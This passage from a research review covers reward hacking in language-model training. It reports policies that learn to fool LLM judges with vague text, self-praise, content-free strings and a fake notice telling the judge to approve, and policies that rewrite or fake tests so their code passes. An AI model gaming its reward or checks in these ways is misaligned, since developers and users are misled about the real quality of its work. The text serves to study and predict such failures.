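Suppose GPT-4o-mini newly credits five criteria with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the ones with weights of 4 and 2. The exploitation rate is then (4 + 2)/15, or 40%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure probably understates exploitation.

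The rate rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run and from 63% to 75% in the science run, then stayed near those levels. By the end, most of the new credit in both runs was for criteria that no panel member considered met.

The rate can rise because the policy is gaining less genuine credit, even if it isn't exploiting the judge more often. If it gains 39 points of false credit and 61 of genuine credit, the rate is 39%. If the genuine credit then drops to 21 points because the policy is running out of real improvements, the rate rises to 65% with no change in false credit. Mahmoud and colleagues report that false credits became more numerous during training, so the drop in genuine credit can't be the whole explanation, but it probably contributed.

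The panel's scores support that interpretation. The table shows the average reward from the panel, which credited a criterion only when all three models accepted it. The last column shows the medical policy's score on 1,000 HealthBench questions, as graded by GPT-4.1.

| Training step | Panel, medicine (%) | Panel, science (%) | HealthBench, medicine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 30.2 | 21.4 |
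| 50 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 25.5 |
| 150 | 35.8 | 33.9 | 27.5 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 35.3 | 29.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| 300 | 36.9 | 34.3 | 28.2 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 35.5 | 28.5 |
| 400 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 27.7 |

These curves level off more than they fall. At step 450, the medical policy still had about 85% of its largest gain under the panel, and the science policy about 91%. On HealthBench, the medical policy lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200. A plateau is enough for reward hacking as defined here, since GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while real quality stalled. But a developer who stopped at step 450 would still have had a better model than at the start, by the panel's reading of the rubric. (Judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.)

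Yang and colleagues' science policy lost far more, even though both studies used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and rubrics from the same collection, so the judge alone doesn't determine how far the gold score falls. The studies used different policies. They also tested them differently: Mahmoud and colleagues' panel graded answers to questions like those used in training, while Yang and colleagues used separate benchmarks. Nobody has determined which of these differences matters.

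### Three kinds of judge error

To find out why GPT-4o-mini gave so much false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's objections, and had it describe the judge's mistake in one sentence without mentioning the topic. A smaller model sorted the sentences into three groups of nearly equal size. The examples in the table are invented and use the earlier rubric for a sprained ankle.

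| The judge's error | Share of false credits (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0 | The criterion asks for ice with a time limit, and the answer mentions only ice |
| Treats something unstated as if it were there | 34.6 | The criterion asks when to see a doctor, and the answer only advises keeping an eye on the ankle |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4 | The criterion asks for a compression bandage, and the answer recommends supportive shoes |

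The shares cover 53,447 false credits from four runs, including two with a stronger training judge. The shares varied little over training, between the two fields, or between the two judges. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that training produces more exploitation but doesn't change the kind.

That conclusion is sound for the judge's errors but less informative about the policy's behavior. A policy might begin with vague remarks that touch on a criterion and later switch to long outlines that name every topic. In both cases, the judge could be accepting something related to the criterion but different from what it requires, so the proportions would stay the same while the answers changed completely. The stable proportions are still useful because they suggest that a developer could find a judge's main weaknesses early in a run.

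### Runs without a first rise

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the growing gap between proxy score and real quality as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. The initial improvement in real quality is less dependable. Wang trained policies on school arithmetic in 12 pairings of policy and judge, and average accuracy on test problems did not rise by as much as 4 points in any of them. When a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of its test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

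Wang measured that accuracy with the policy always choosing its most probable next word. The accuracy of answers sampled randomly during training did rise early in 11 of the 12 pairings before falling again. Wang tested the same policy on the same problems both ways after 50 steps. Accuracy had risen by 13 points with random sampling but by only 0.4 points with the most probable words. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it was already most likely to give.

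A gold curve can therefore rise without much new ability, which could explain some of the early improvement in the rubric runs. The judge is also not always the reason a curve fails to rise. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, but the 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no clear gain. For the smaller policy, even a perfect judge might not have produced an initial rise within 150 steps.

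### Gradual drift and sudden jumps

In the rubric runs, the two curves separated over hundreds of steps. Gradual drift is plausible when a policy exploits many small errors, since each question has its own criteria and adding a vague paragraph sometimes satisfies one more of them. Hacking can also seem to appear suddenly. In Su's anomalous run, scores stayed flat for about 400 steps and then rose sharply. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the judge could reward a rare pattern a few hundred times before that pattern came to dominate the policy's outputs.

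The reward curve can jump without a sudden change in how the policy learns. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick and that training doubles this share every 20 steps. After 100 steps, the trick appears in about 3% of answers, too few to stand out from the ordinary variation in the reward. A sample of 50 answers at that point would contain one or two examples on average. The share reaches 13% after 140 steps and 51% after 180. It grows at the same rate throughout, but on a chart it looks like a flat line followed by a jump.

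The training reward doesn't show either kind of hacking, because it is the sum of genuine and false credit. Suppose an average answer earns 60 points of genuine credit and 30 of false credit, then 45 and 50 after another 100 steps. The reward has risen from 90 to 95 even though the answers have become a quarter worse. A sudden jump is visible in the reward, but it may have a harmless cause, such as the policy learning to put its answers in a format that the judge can read.

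Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward doesn't help either. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score was highest at the last check or the one before it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel's score had peaked much earlier. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the training reward averaged 98% over the last 200 steps, so it could barely move, whatever happened to the answers.

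## What decides which flaw is exploited, and when?

A judge usually has many flaws, but a policy tends to settle on one or two of them. Which ones it exploits, and when, probably depends on how often the policy already produces each trick and how reliably the judge rewards it. In the earlier example of a trick that doubles every 20 steps, a starting share of one answer in 100, instead of one in 1,000, would have brought the takeover forward by about 66 steps. The two influences are hard to separate in ordinary runs, because researchers know neither the judge's flaws nor the real quality of the answers. Two studies from 2026 addressed this problem, one by adding a known flaw to the judge and the other by planting known exploits in the policy.

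### A judge with a known flaw

In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues' training environment, two prompted Qwen3.5-27B judges grade each answer. The first applies the rubric and gives a clean score between 0 and 1. The second looks for a single superficial feature, and the program adds a 0.5 bonus if the judge finds it. Qwen3-4B trains on the sum. The clean score still reflects any biases the judge already had, but the researchers know exactly how much of the reward comes from the bias they added.

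They tried four features on two sets of tasks, with one feature per run: a particular word or phrase ("empower" for instruction following, "feel free" for medical questions), a warm closing remark, self-praise, and a fixed format such as an answer in three labelled parts.

The researchers track two quantities to find when hacking begins. The first is the reward gap, which is the average difference between the score with the bonus and the clean score. The bonus is worth 0.5, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earn it. The second is the share of high-scoring answers (0.99 or more) that contain the shortcut, according to simple text-matching rules. This share overstates how common the shortcut is, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while one without it needs 0.99. The reward gap avoids this bias because it is averaged over all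 answers.

Onset is the first step at which the gap and the share, both smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds. Because any single threshold is arbitrary, the researchers try 12 pairs, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and use the most common onset step. The table's last column gives each policy's score on a benchmark for its kind of task, IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine.

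| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Set phrase | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 36.1 |
| Medical | Fixed format | – | never | – | – |
| Instructions | Set word | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 27.3 |
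| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Warm closing | – | never | – | – |

Policies trained without any bonus scored 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench. Self-praise did the most damage in both sets, although the policy took longest to learn it, leaving the policy well below its starting scores of 42.8 and 31.7. A developer can't assume that a flaw is minor just because the policy hasn't exploited it after 400 steps.

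### Shortcuts that go with worse answers

Every bonus was worth the same, so its size can't explain why one onset came at step 68 and another at step 478. Wang and colleagues looked instead at whether each shortcut tended to occur in good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5, and calculated

odds ratio = (odds of the shortcut in good answers) / (odds of the shortcut in other answers)

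If 5% of good answers and 9% of other answers contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (5/95)/(9/91), or about 0.53. A ratio of 1 means the shortcut is equally common in both groups.

A low ratio should delay the onset because the bonus must offset a worse answer. Suppose typical answers earn 0.8 and self-praise adds 0.5. An answer with self-praise and a clean score of 0.4 gets 0.9 in total, which is barely above average, so training reinforces it weakly. With a clean score of 0.8, it would get 1.3.

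Within each set of tasks, the shortcuts appeared in order of their odds ratios, from highest to lowest. Chance would produce this order in both sets about once in 36 tries. However, the three shortcuts that appeared first have ratios close to 1, so they were about equally common in good and bad answers. The evidence fits the narrower claim that a shortcut takes longer to spread if it tends to accompany worse answers.

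The ratios are also a poor guide to onset across tasks. The researchers repeated the medical phrase run and the instruction format run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both bonuses, the format had a higher ratio than the phrase but a much later onset. With the 0.3 bonus, the format's ratio was 0.88 against 0.79 for the phrase, and its onset was at step 316 against 133. With the 1.0 bonus, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87, and the onsets were at steps 262 and 70.

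Frequency is a rival explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited two of the features because they are rare in those tasks. The warm closing was the first shortcut the policy exploited on medical questions, where kind words to the patient are natural, but the policy never exploited it in instruction following. The odds ratio doesn't measure frequency. If self-praise appeared in 0.05% of good answers and 0.09% of the others, the ratio would be nearly the same as for 5% and 9%, but the policy would produce self-praise by chance a hundred times less often.

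Once the policy had found a shortcut, its use grew by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in five of the six hacked runs. The exception was the run with the fixed format. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the set words every time, a warm closing in 99% of trials and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. They conclude that a shortcut spreads more slowly if it is hard for the policy to write.

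The runs with different bonuses give some support to this. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, so a larger bonus didn't make it spread faster. The same result would also occur if the format was spreading for reasons unrelated to the bonus. Measuring the share of three-part answers in a run without a bonus would help to tell these explanations apart.

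### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues instead changed the policy and left seven existing judges as they were. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2,000 of its own correct solutions to maths problems, after replacing some of them with content-free strings from their 14 families. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy, rotating these percentages among the families, so that a string could be common in one version and rare in another while each judge's rating of it stayed the same.

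Before reinforcement learning, they measured how often each version produced each pattern, using 4,000 sampled answers per difficulty level, and how often each judge accepted the string, using 471 problems. The exposure of a pattern is the number of rewarded answers it can be expected to earn per training step:

exposure = N × p × FPR

A pattern's exposure is N × p × FPR, where N is the number of answers per step (256 in these runs), p is the share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Suppose 2% of answers claim authority ("after analysing this problem with my advanced algorithms") and the judge accepts 61% of these. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or 3.1 rewarded answers per step. If another 1% assert only that the answer is correct and provable, and the judge accepts 90% of those, their exposure is 2.3. The policy should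 exploit the claim of authority first, even though the judge accepts the other pattern more often.

Of the 36 main runs, 33 had planted patterns and three were controls without any. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once its rate of wrong but accepted answers was at least 5 percentage points above the starting level at two consecutive checks, ten steps apart. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to qualify was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of its false-positive rate and its production rate. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six runs, the highest production rate in two, and neither in five.

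The false-positive rate alone does better at the easier task of telling exploited patterns from unexploited ones. Given one of each from the 24 runs with the four main judges, it ranks the exploited pattern higher 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. Ranking by the judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers does so only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Exposure also helps to explain why the policy trained by Huang and colleagues exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the model it was fine-tuned from. Lyu and colleagues used the same two judges on hard problems, and their policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The original accepted the reasoning heading on 37% of problems, compared with 61% for the fine-tuned judge, and it also accepted the lone brace much less often. The original judge did have flaws to exploit, but the policy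 triggered them often enough in only one run.

Patterns with higher exposure also took off earlier. In the 12 runs, the onset step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so the two patterns in the example would take off at about steps 88 and 119 if each were on its own. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Of the 21 planted runs on hard problems, 13 had a pattern above that level, and 12 of those ended in exploitation. None of the other eight did. The threshold may be lower in runs longer than 300 steps, which give patterns with lower exposure more time to take hold.

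### Predictions made before training

In the main runs, strings replaced a large share of the fine-tuning examples, about a quarter. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often, and they recorded their predictions before training.

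| Run | Pattern | Share of answers (%) | Accepted by the judge (%) | Exposure | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13 | 61 | 3.33 | 60 |
| | Claim to be correct | 0.59 | 90 | 1.35 | never |
| 2 | Claim of authority | 2.16 | 61 | 3.37 | 50 |
| | Claim to be correct | 0.39 | 90 | 0.89 | 70 |
| 3 | Lone brace | 2.46 | 69 | 4.33 | 40 |
| | Reasoning heading | 0.66 | 86 | 1.46 | 50 |
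| 4 | Lone brace | 2.58 | 69 | 4.55 | 40 |
| | Reasoning heading | 0.56 | 86 | 1.24 | 170 |
| 5 | Claim to be correct | 1.40 | 90 | 3.23 | 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.87 | 30 | 1.43 | never |
| 6 | Claim to be correct | 1.59 | 90 | 3.66 | 50 |
| | Fake system notice | 2.02 | 30 | 1.55 | never |

The pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first in all six runs. Predictions based on the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in runs 1 to 4, and those based on the production rate alone would have been wrong in runs 5 and 6. Exploitation began earlier than the formula predicted, at 62% to 73% of the expected step, but within the range the researchers had recorded.

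Four other runs simulated a developer patching one flaw. Each repeated a main run but added a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the same exploit won as in the main run. In the other two, the rule blocked the exploit that had won, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps because another pattern took its place.

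Exposure correctly predicted which flaw would be exploited in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted none of them. In the fourth run, exposure predicted a fake system notice that told the judge to approve the answer. The judge accepted answers with this notice on 30% of problems, only slightly more than the 26% of ordinary answers it accepted at the start, so using the notice gave almost no advantage under GRPO.

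### When one exploit replaces another

In runs 2, 3 and 4, the second pattern had overtaken the first by step 300, despite its low exposure at the start. This happened because GRPO compares answers within a group, so a pattern gains, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. At the start of run 3, the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers, so the brace (accepted 69% of the time) and the heading (86%) both gained. The brace spread first because the policy wrote it almost four times as often. Once braces filled most groups, average acceptance approached 69%, and only the heading still gave an answer an advantage.

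Six runs in the study had a second exploit, and in each the judge accepted it more often than the first. To replace the first exploit, the second must also still appear in the policy's answers. In run 1, claims to be correct had a higher false-positive rate than claims of authority, but the policy had stopped claiming to be correct, so it continued to claim authority.

Exposure measured at the start of training predicts which flaw the policy will exploit first, but it is a poor guide to where a long run will end up. After the first exploit, training tends to favour the flaw that the judge over-rewards most, as long as the policy still occasionally produces outputs that trigger it.

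### Why hard questions matter

All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the starting policy solved it in one or two of eight attempts, and easy if it solved it in five to seven. They ran 12 matched pairs, each with one run on hard problems and one on easy problems, using the same judge and the same version of the policy. The policy exploited the judge in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones.

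In a group of eight answers with yes-or-no rewards, the advantage of an accepted answer is

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. (This version calculates the group's spread with a divisor of seven instead of eight, so the values are slightly smaller than in the earlier formula.) If the judge accepts only one answer, q is 1/8 and the advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, the advantage is about 0.5. A wrongly accepted string on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, and GRPO reinforces it about five times as strongly.

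Rejections matter too. When the judge accepts six answers, each of the two rejected ones has an advantage of −1.6, compared with −0.35 for a rejected answer when only one succeeds. An exploit that sometimes fails therefore costs the policy more on easy problems. The average effect is proportional to

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted around 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. For a string with a false-positive rate of 61%, the formula gives +1.03 on the hard problems, where the string spreads, and −0.06 on the easy ones, where it slowly fades even though the judge is the same. Some patterns on easy problems failed to spread despite exposures as high as 9.4, nearly five times the level that mattered on hard ones.

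The judges accepted 14.7% of the content-free answers on both hard and easy problems, so they weren't more lenient on the hard ones. Dropping the division by the group's spread, as Dr. GRPO does, would still give an accepted answer about twice the advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. But the hard and easy problems came from the two source datasets in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only difference between them.

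Easy tasks don't always protect a judge, as Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows, although its experiment used a program instead of a judge. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B to write short texts under constraints such as a fixed number of sentences, and secretly rewarded the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps when the model got credit for the constraints only if it satisfied all of them, which it almost never did. This took 47 steps when only the easiest constraint counted and the model always met it, and 77 steps when the model got partial credit for seven constraints and could gradually improve.

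The results are compatible because the exploits differ. A lone brace replaces the solution, so it competes with correct answers and loses if they are common. The secret word "silver" is added to a text that may already be perfect, and once every text in a group has full marks for the task, only that word separates them. Self-praise and the other CHERRL features are also additions, so easy questions might protect a rubric judge less than they protected Lyu and colleagues' judges.

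### Where the first examples come from

Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns because natural examples were rare. Even if a judge had accepted every natural example, the total exposure would have been under 0.03, about 70 times too low, which is consistent with the lack of exploitation in the unplanted control runs. Exploitation was also more common at larger doses, though this trend could be due to chance (p = 0.056). Across the 24 main-judge runs, none of the 112 combinations of run and pattern at the 0.3% dose ended in exploitation, compared with two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%.

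The experiments explain only which exploit prevails once a policy can reach several. Some policies get to that point without planting, as Huang and colleagues' policy did.

Fine-tuning data can also supply the first examples by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns a number puzzle into a programming task. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it receives one file for its solution and another containing the test. It can edit both files, and the reward depends on whether the test passes. If the model rewrites the test so that every solution passes, the false-positive rate is 100%, so exposure depends only on how often the model does this.

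The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to prepare such data. In about 1.2% of these, or about 190, o4-mini had cheated without being told to. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which only two of six models went on to hack heavily during reinforcement learning, used this data.

One of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B, had not cheated before this fine-tuning but cheated on 96% of the test puzzles afterward. When the researchers removed the 190 cheating examples and repeated the training, its cheating stayed near zero, so those examples were the cause.

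The amount of contamination also affected when cheating began. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 3 billion parameters on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. All three models began to cheat latest when the share was 5%.

The examples may also determine which trick a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen examples of o4-mini tampering with the test, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat without any examples and changed the target number to one it could reach. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

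### How far can anyone predict the onset?

A rare exploit takes longer to emerge but may still do so. In another experiment, Prime Intellect had the same small model write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training (%) | Steps until half of the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.6 | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.8 | 11 |
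| midnight | 1.6 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47 | 44 |
| copper | 0.31 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16 | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of stories and was still rising when the run stopped at step 100. The relationship is looser than the one Lyu and colleagues found. Their formula implies that a pattern five times as rare takes five times as long, but "midnight" needed only seven more steps than "forgotten". Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times as high and a different definition of takeover, so it would be unwise to treat either relationship as general. Extrapolated to an exposure of 0.03, Lyu and colleagues' formula puts the onset at around step 10,000, far outside the range of the data it is based on.

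Very rare exploits are also hard to measure in advance. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 sampled answers, its true share could still be as high as 0.075%. That limit was low enough for Lyu and colleagues, because every winning exploit in their study had at least ten times that exposure, but a rarer exploit could grow over a long run. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate such small probabilities by steering a model towards the exploit and then correcting for the steering. Early in training, the method underestimated the real rates by orders of magnitude.

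Even the exact rate of cheating at the start of training doesn't determine when cheating becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) compared 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 policies with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The policies could cheat by writing their own lenient test or by hard-coding the answers to visible examples. The paper defines onset as the first training step at which half of the answers contain a cheat. Some policies that cheated more at the start reached onset later than others that cheated less. Onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and it varied by chance between repeated runs of the same recipe.

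This is consistent with the results on exposure, which compare patterns within a single run and so under the same recipe. More answers per problem made hacking start earlier, as a larger N in the exposure formula would suggest. Training on easy problems first also led to early hacking, perhaps because the hard problems then came all together, with few correct answers to compete with the exploit.

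Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of the smaller policy and used it to predict the onset of hacking in the larger one under eight new recipes. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3%, while estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%. A developer who sees no early hacking in a few runs of a recipe has therefore learned less than it might seem.

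## Does the small size of the policy matter?

Comparisons across sizes don't show that small policies are generally more prone to reward hacking. If they were, the experiments described so far would be a poor guide to larger models. Policies with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters have learned to exploit the same weak judge, and the smallest didn't consistently lose the most quality. Size does affect which exploits a policy can carry out, so larger policies sometimes hack more.

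### Arguments for an effect in each direction

One reason to expect more hacking from small policies is that they may gain less from improving their answers. Suppose a large and a small policy each gain 20 points during training by exploiting the judge's errors, while better answers earn the large policy another 20 points and the small one only 5. Exploiting errors then accounts for half of the large policy's gain and 80% of the small one's. The small policy's score is therefore a worse measure of its progress, even though both policies exploited the judge equally.

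There is some evidence that false credit is easier to learn. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment that used only 20% of the maths training data. On new problems, this hurt a policy rewarded for correct answers more than one rewarded for convincing a judge. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all kinds of question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. They didn't vary the policy's size in this experiment, so it supports only the argument's premise.

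Also, more questions are hard for small policies. In the experiments with planted exploits, which all used policies with 1.5 billion parameters, empty phrases spread on problems the policy rarely solved and faded on problems it usually solved. A problem that is hard for that policy may be easy for one with 8 billion parameters, and the phrase would then have to compete with many correct answers.

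On the other hand, a larger policy can write things that a small one can't. Qwen3-4B produced one of the rewarded formats in only 66% of trials even when researchers asked for it directly. A larger policy's mistakes may also be harder to notice because the rest of the answer is competent.

### The same recipe at three sizes

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes with the same recipe and the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the gold judge's highest score for each policy, then each judge's average score over steps 400 to 600. The gap is the difference between the two averages, and the fall is the gold judge's highest score minus its average.

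| Questions | Policy | Gold peak (%) | Late gold (%) | Late proxy (%) | Gap (points) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 | 40.3 | 3.0 |
| Medical | 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 70.1 | 46.9 | 4.7 |
| Medical | 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 66.3 | 50.0 | 3.5 |
| Science | 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 87.6 | 37.2 | 17.1 |
| Science | 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 88.2 | 46.6 | 21.6 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 82.5 | 48.1 | 15.9 |

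The gap between the judge's scores and the gold scores is wider for smaller policies in both fields, but this isn't clear evidence that they hack more. GPT-4o-mini gave all three policies similar scores, so the difference in the gap comes mainly from the gold scores, and most of it already existed at the peak. On medical questions, the 8B policy's gold score was 11.4 points higher than the 1.7B policy's at their peaks and 11.9 points higher late in training. The wider gap is therefore largely the result of a generous judge giving a weak policy nearly the same score as a better one.

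In absolute terms, the falls don't follow policy size. The 4B policy lost the most in both fields, and the 1.7B policy lost about as much as the 8B one. As a share of the peak, the 8B policy lost the least, 10% in medicine and 25% in science, while the smaller two lost 17% to 18% in medicine and 32% to 34% in science. This could be a real advantage, but each figure comes from a single run. When Yang and colleagues ran a 4B medical policy twice with their remedy, the late gold scores were 23.1% and 26.2%, so chance could explain the differences between the medical falls.

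### Larger policies under the same weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues extended the comparison to larger policies by training Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At every size, the exploitation rate (the share of new credit that the whole panel rejects) began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. They conclude that, in their setting, hacking under a weak judge isn't limited to small models.

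As in the runs by Yang and colleagues, the training judge's scores converged while the stronger judges gave the larger policies higher scores. The larger policies therefore ended with less disputed credit in total, but their exploitation rate, the false share of the credit newly gained between checks, was similar. Whether they hacked less depends on which measure matters. The total is more relevant to the quality of the finished model, and the exploitation rate to what the model is still learning in training.

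The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy and step 400 for the 32B policy, where its run ended. This is only weak evidence that the largest policy resisted hacking for longer. The curves are nearly flat, and at every size the panel scored the checkpoint with the highest training reward less than two points below the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each size only once.

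In 2022, Gao and colleagues also found that policy size had little effect on over-optimization of learned reward models. They trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold, although the researchers had thought a larger policy might over-optimize faster. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the argument about honest gains. The results were similar with a reward model 250 times as large, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

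### A judge that harmed only the smaller policies

The best evidence that small policies are more fragile comes from Plesner and colleagues, who trained three sizes of Qwen3 against several prompted judges. The table shows HealthBench scores, averaged over three gold judges, before and after training with three of the prompted judges. The scores for all questions include both hard and easier questions.

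| Training judge | Questions | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | Hard | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.08 → 0.03 |
| LFM2-24B | All | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.29 → 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | Hard | 0.16 → 0.08 | 0.15 → 0.09 | 0.08 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.38 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Hard | 0.16 → 0.34 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.08 → 0.26 |
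| Gemma 4 31B | All | 0.33 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.29 → 0.33 |

With LFM2-24B as the judge, the 8B policy improved on hard questions while the smaller two got worse. Across all questions, the 4B policy lost more than half its score, and the 1.7B policy, whose answers had become nearly empty, lost almost all of its score. But with Qwen3-8B as the judge, being larger did not protect a policy.

As with the collapse of the 1.7B policy, the cause may be LFM2-24B's near-random verdicts rather than hacking. Plesner and colleagues also used the same learning rate for all three sizes, which may have suited some better than others.

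A small policy doesn't always have less room to improve without reward hacking, at least by the gold judges' reading of the rubrics. When trained against Gemma 4 31B, one of the best judges in the study, the 1.7B policy gained 0.18 on hard questions, as much as the 8B policy. On all questions, it gained 0.04 and the 8B policy gained 0.09.

### Exploits that require skill

Larger models have hacked more in some settings where the exploit was difficult. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks of different sizes to control simulated traffic, a pandemic response, insulin doses and an Atari game. With five of the nine flawed rewards they wrote, larger networks earned more proxy reward but less true reward, and in four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

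In one traffic task, the network controlled a car joining a highway, and the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never finished its journey. The researchers found no such harm with the other four rewards. In the Atari game, for example, larger networks trained to survive while rarely shooting also scored more points.

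These networks weren't language models, but *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a similar effect in models that write programs. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, and the tests were incomplete, with three loopholes. For instance, a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the correct output succeeded. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but almost none of the full set.

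The 1.5B-parameter policy hacked in about 8% of its answers, compared with 45% to 50% for the 7B and 8B policies and about 65% for a 14B policy. The 14B policy's output at first described its trick as a legitimate way to ensure equality. Later in training, the output stated that the trick didn't solve the problem but would still pass the tests.

This result is compatible with the rubric runs because the exploits demand different skills. A policy needs to know a fair amount about Python to fake equality, but almost any policy can add a vague paragraph to a medical answer. Extra ability can let a policy use a difficult exploit, but it mostly helps the policy earn genuine credit when the exploit is easy at every size. No study has tested this explanation by giving policies of several sizes both an easy and a difficult exploit against the same prompted judge.

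Two other comparisons favour larger models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less hacking as models grew to 32 billion parameters, although even the best combination of size, reward and data had a hacking rate of 11.9%. *SpecBench* (2026), which compares finished coding agents rather than policies in training, reports a larger gap between visible and hidden test results for less capable agents.

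The gap in *SpecBench* also depended on the size of the task. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points on some tasks with over 25,000. If developers give more capable agents longer tasks, those agents could hack less on any given task and still hack as much in practice.

### What carries over to larger models

When a small policy finds a way to fool a judge, the flaw in the judge is real, and a larger policy could probably write the same kind of answer, but it won't necessarily do so. Qwen3-4B learned to fool GPT-4o on factual questions and the 8-billion-parameter model did not, though with one run per size this difference could easily be chance.

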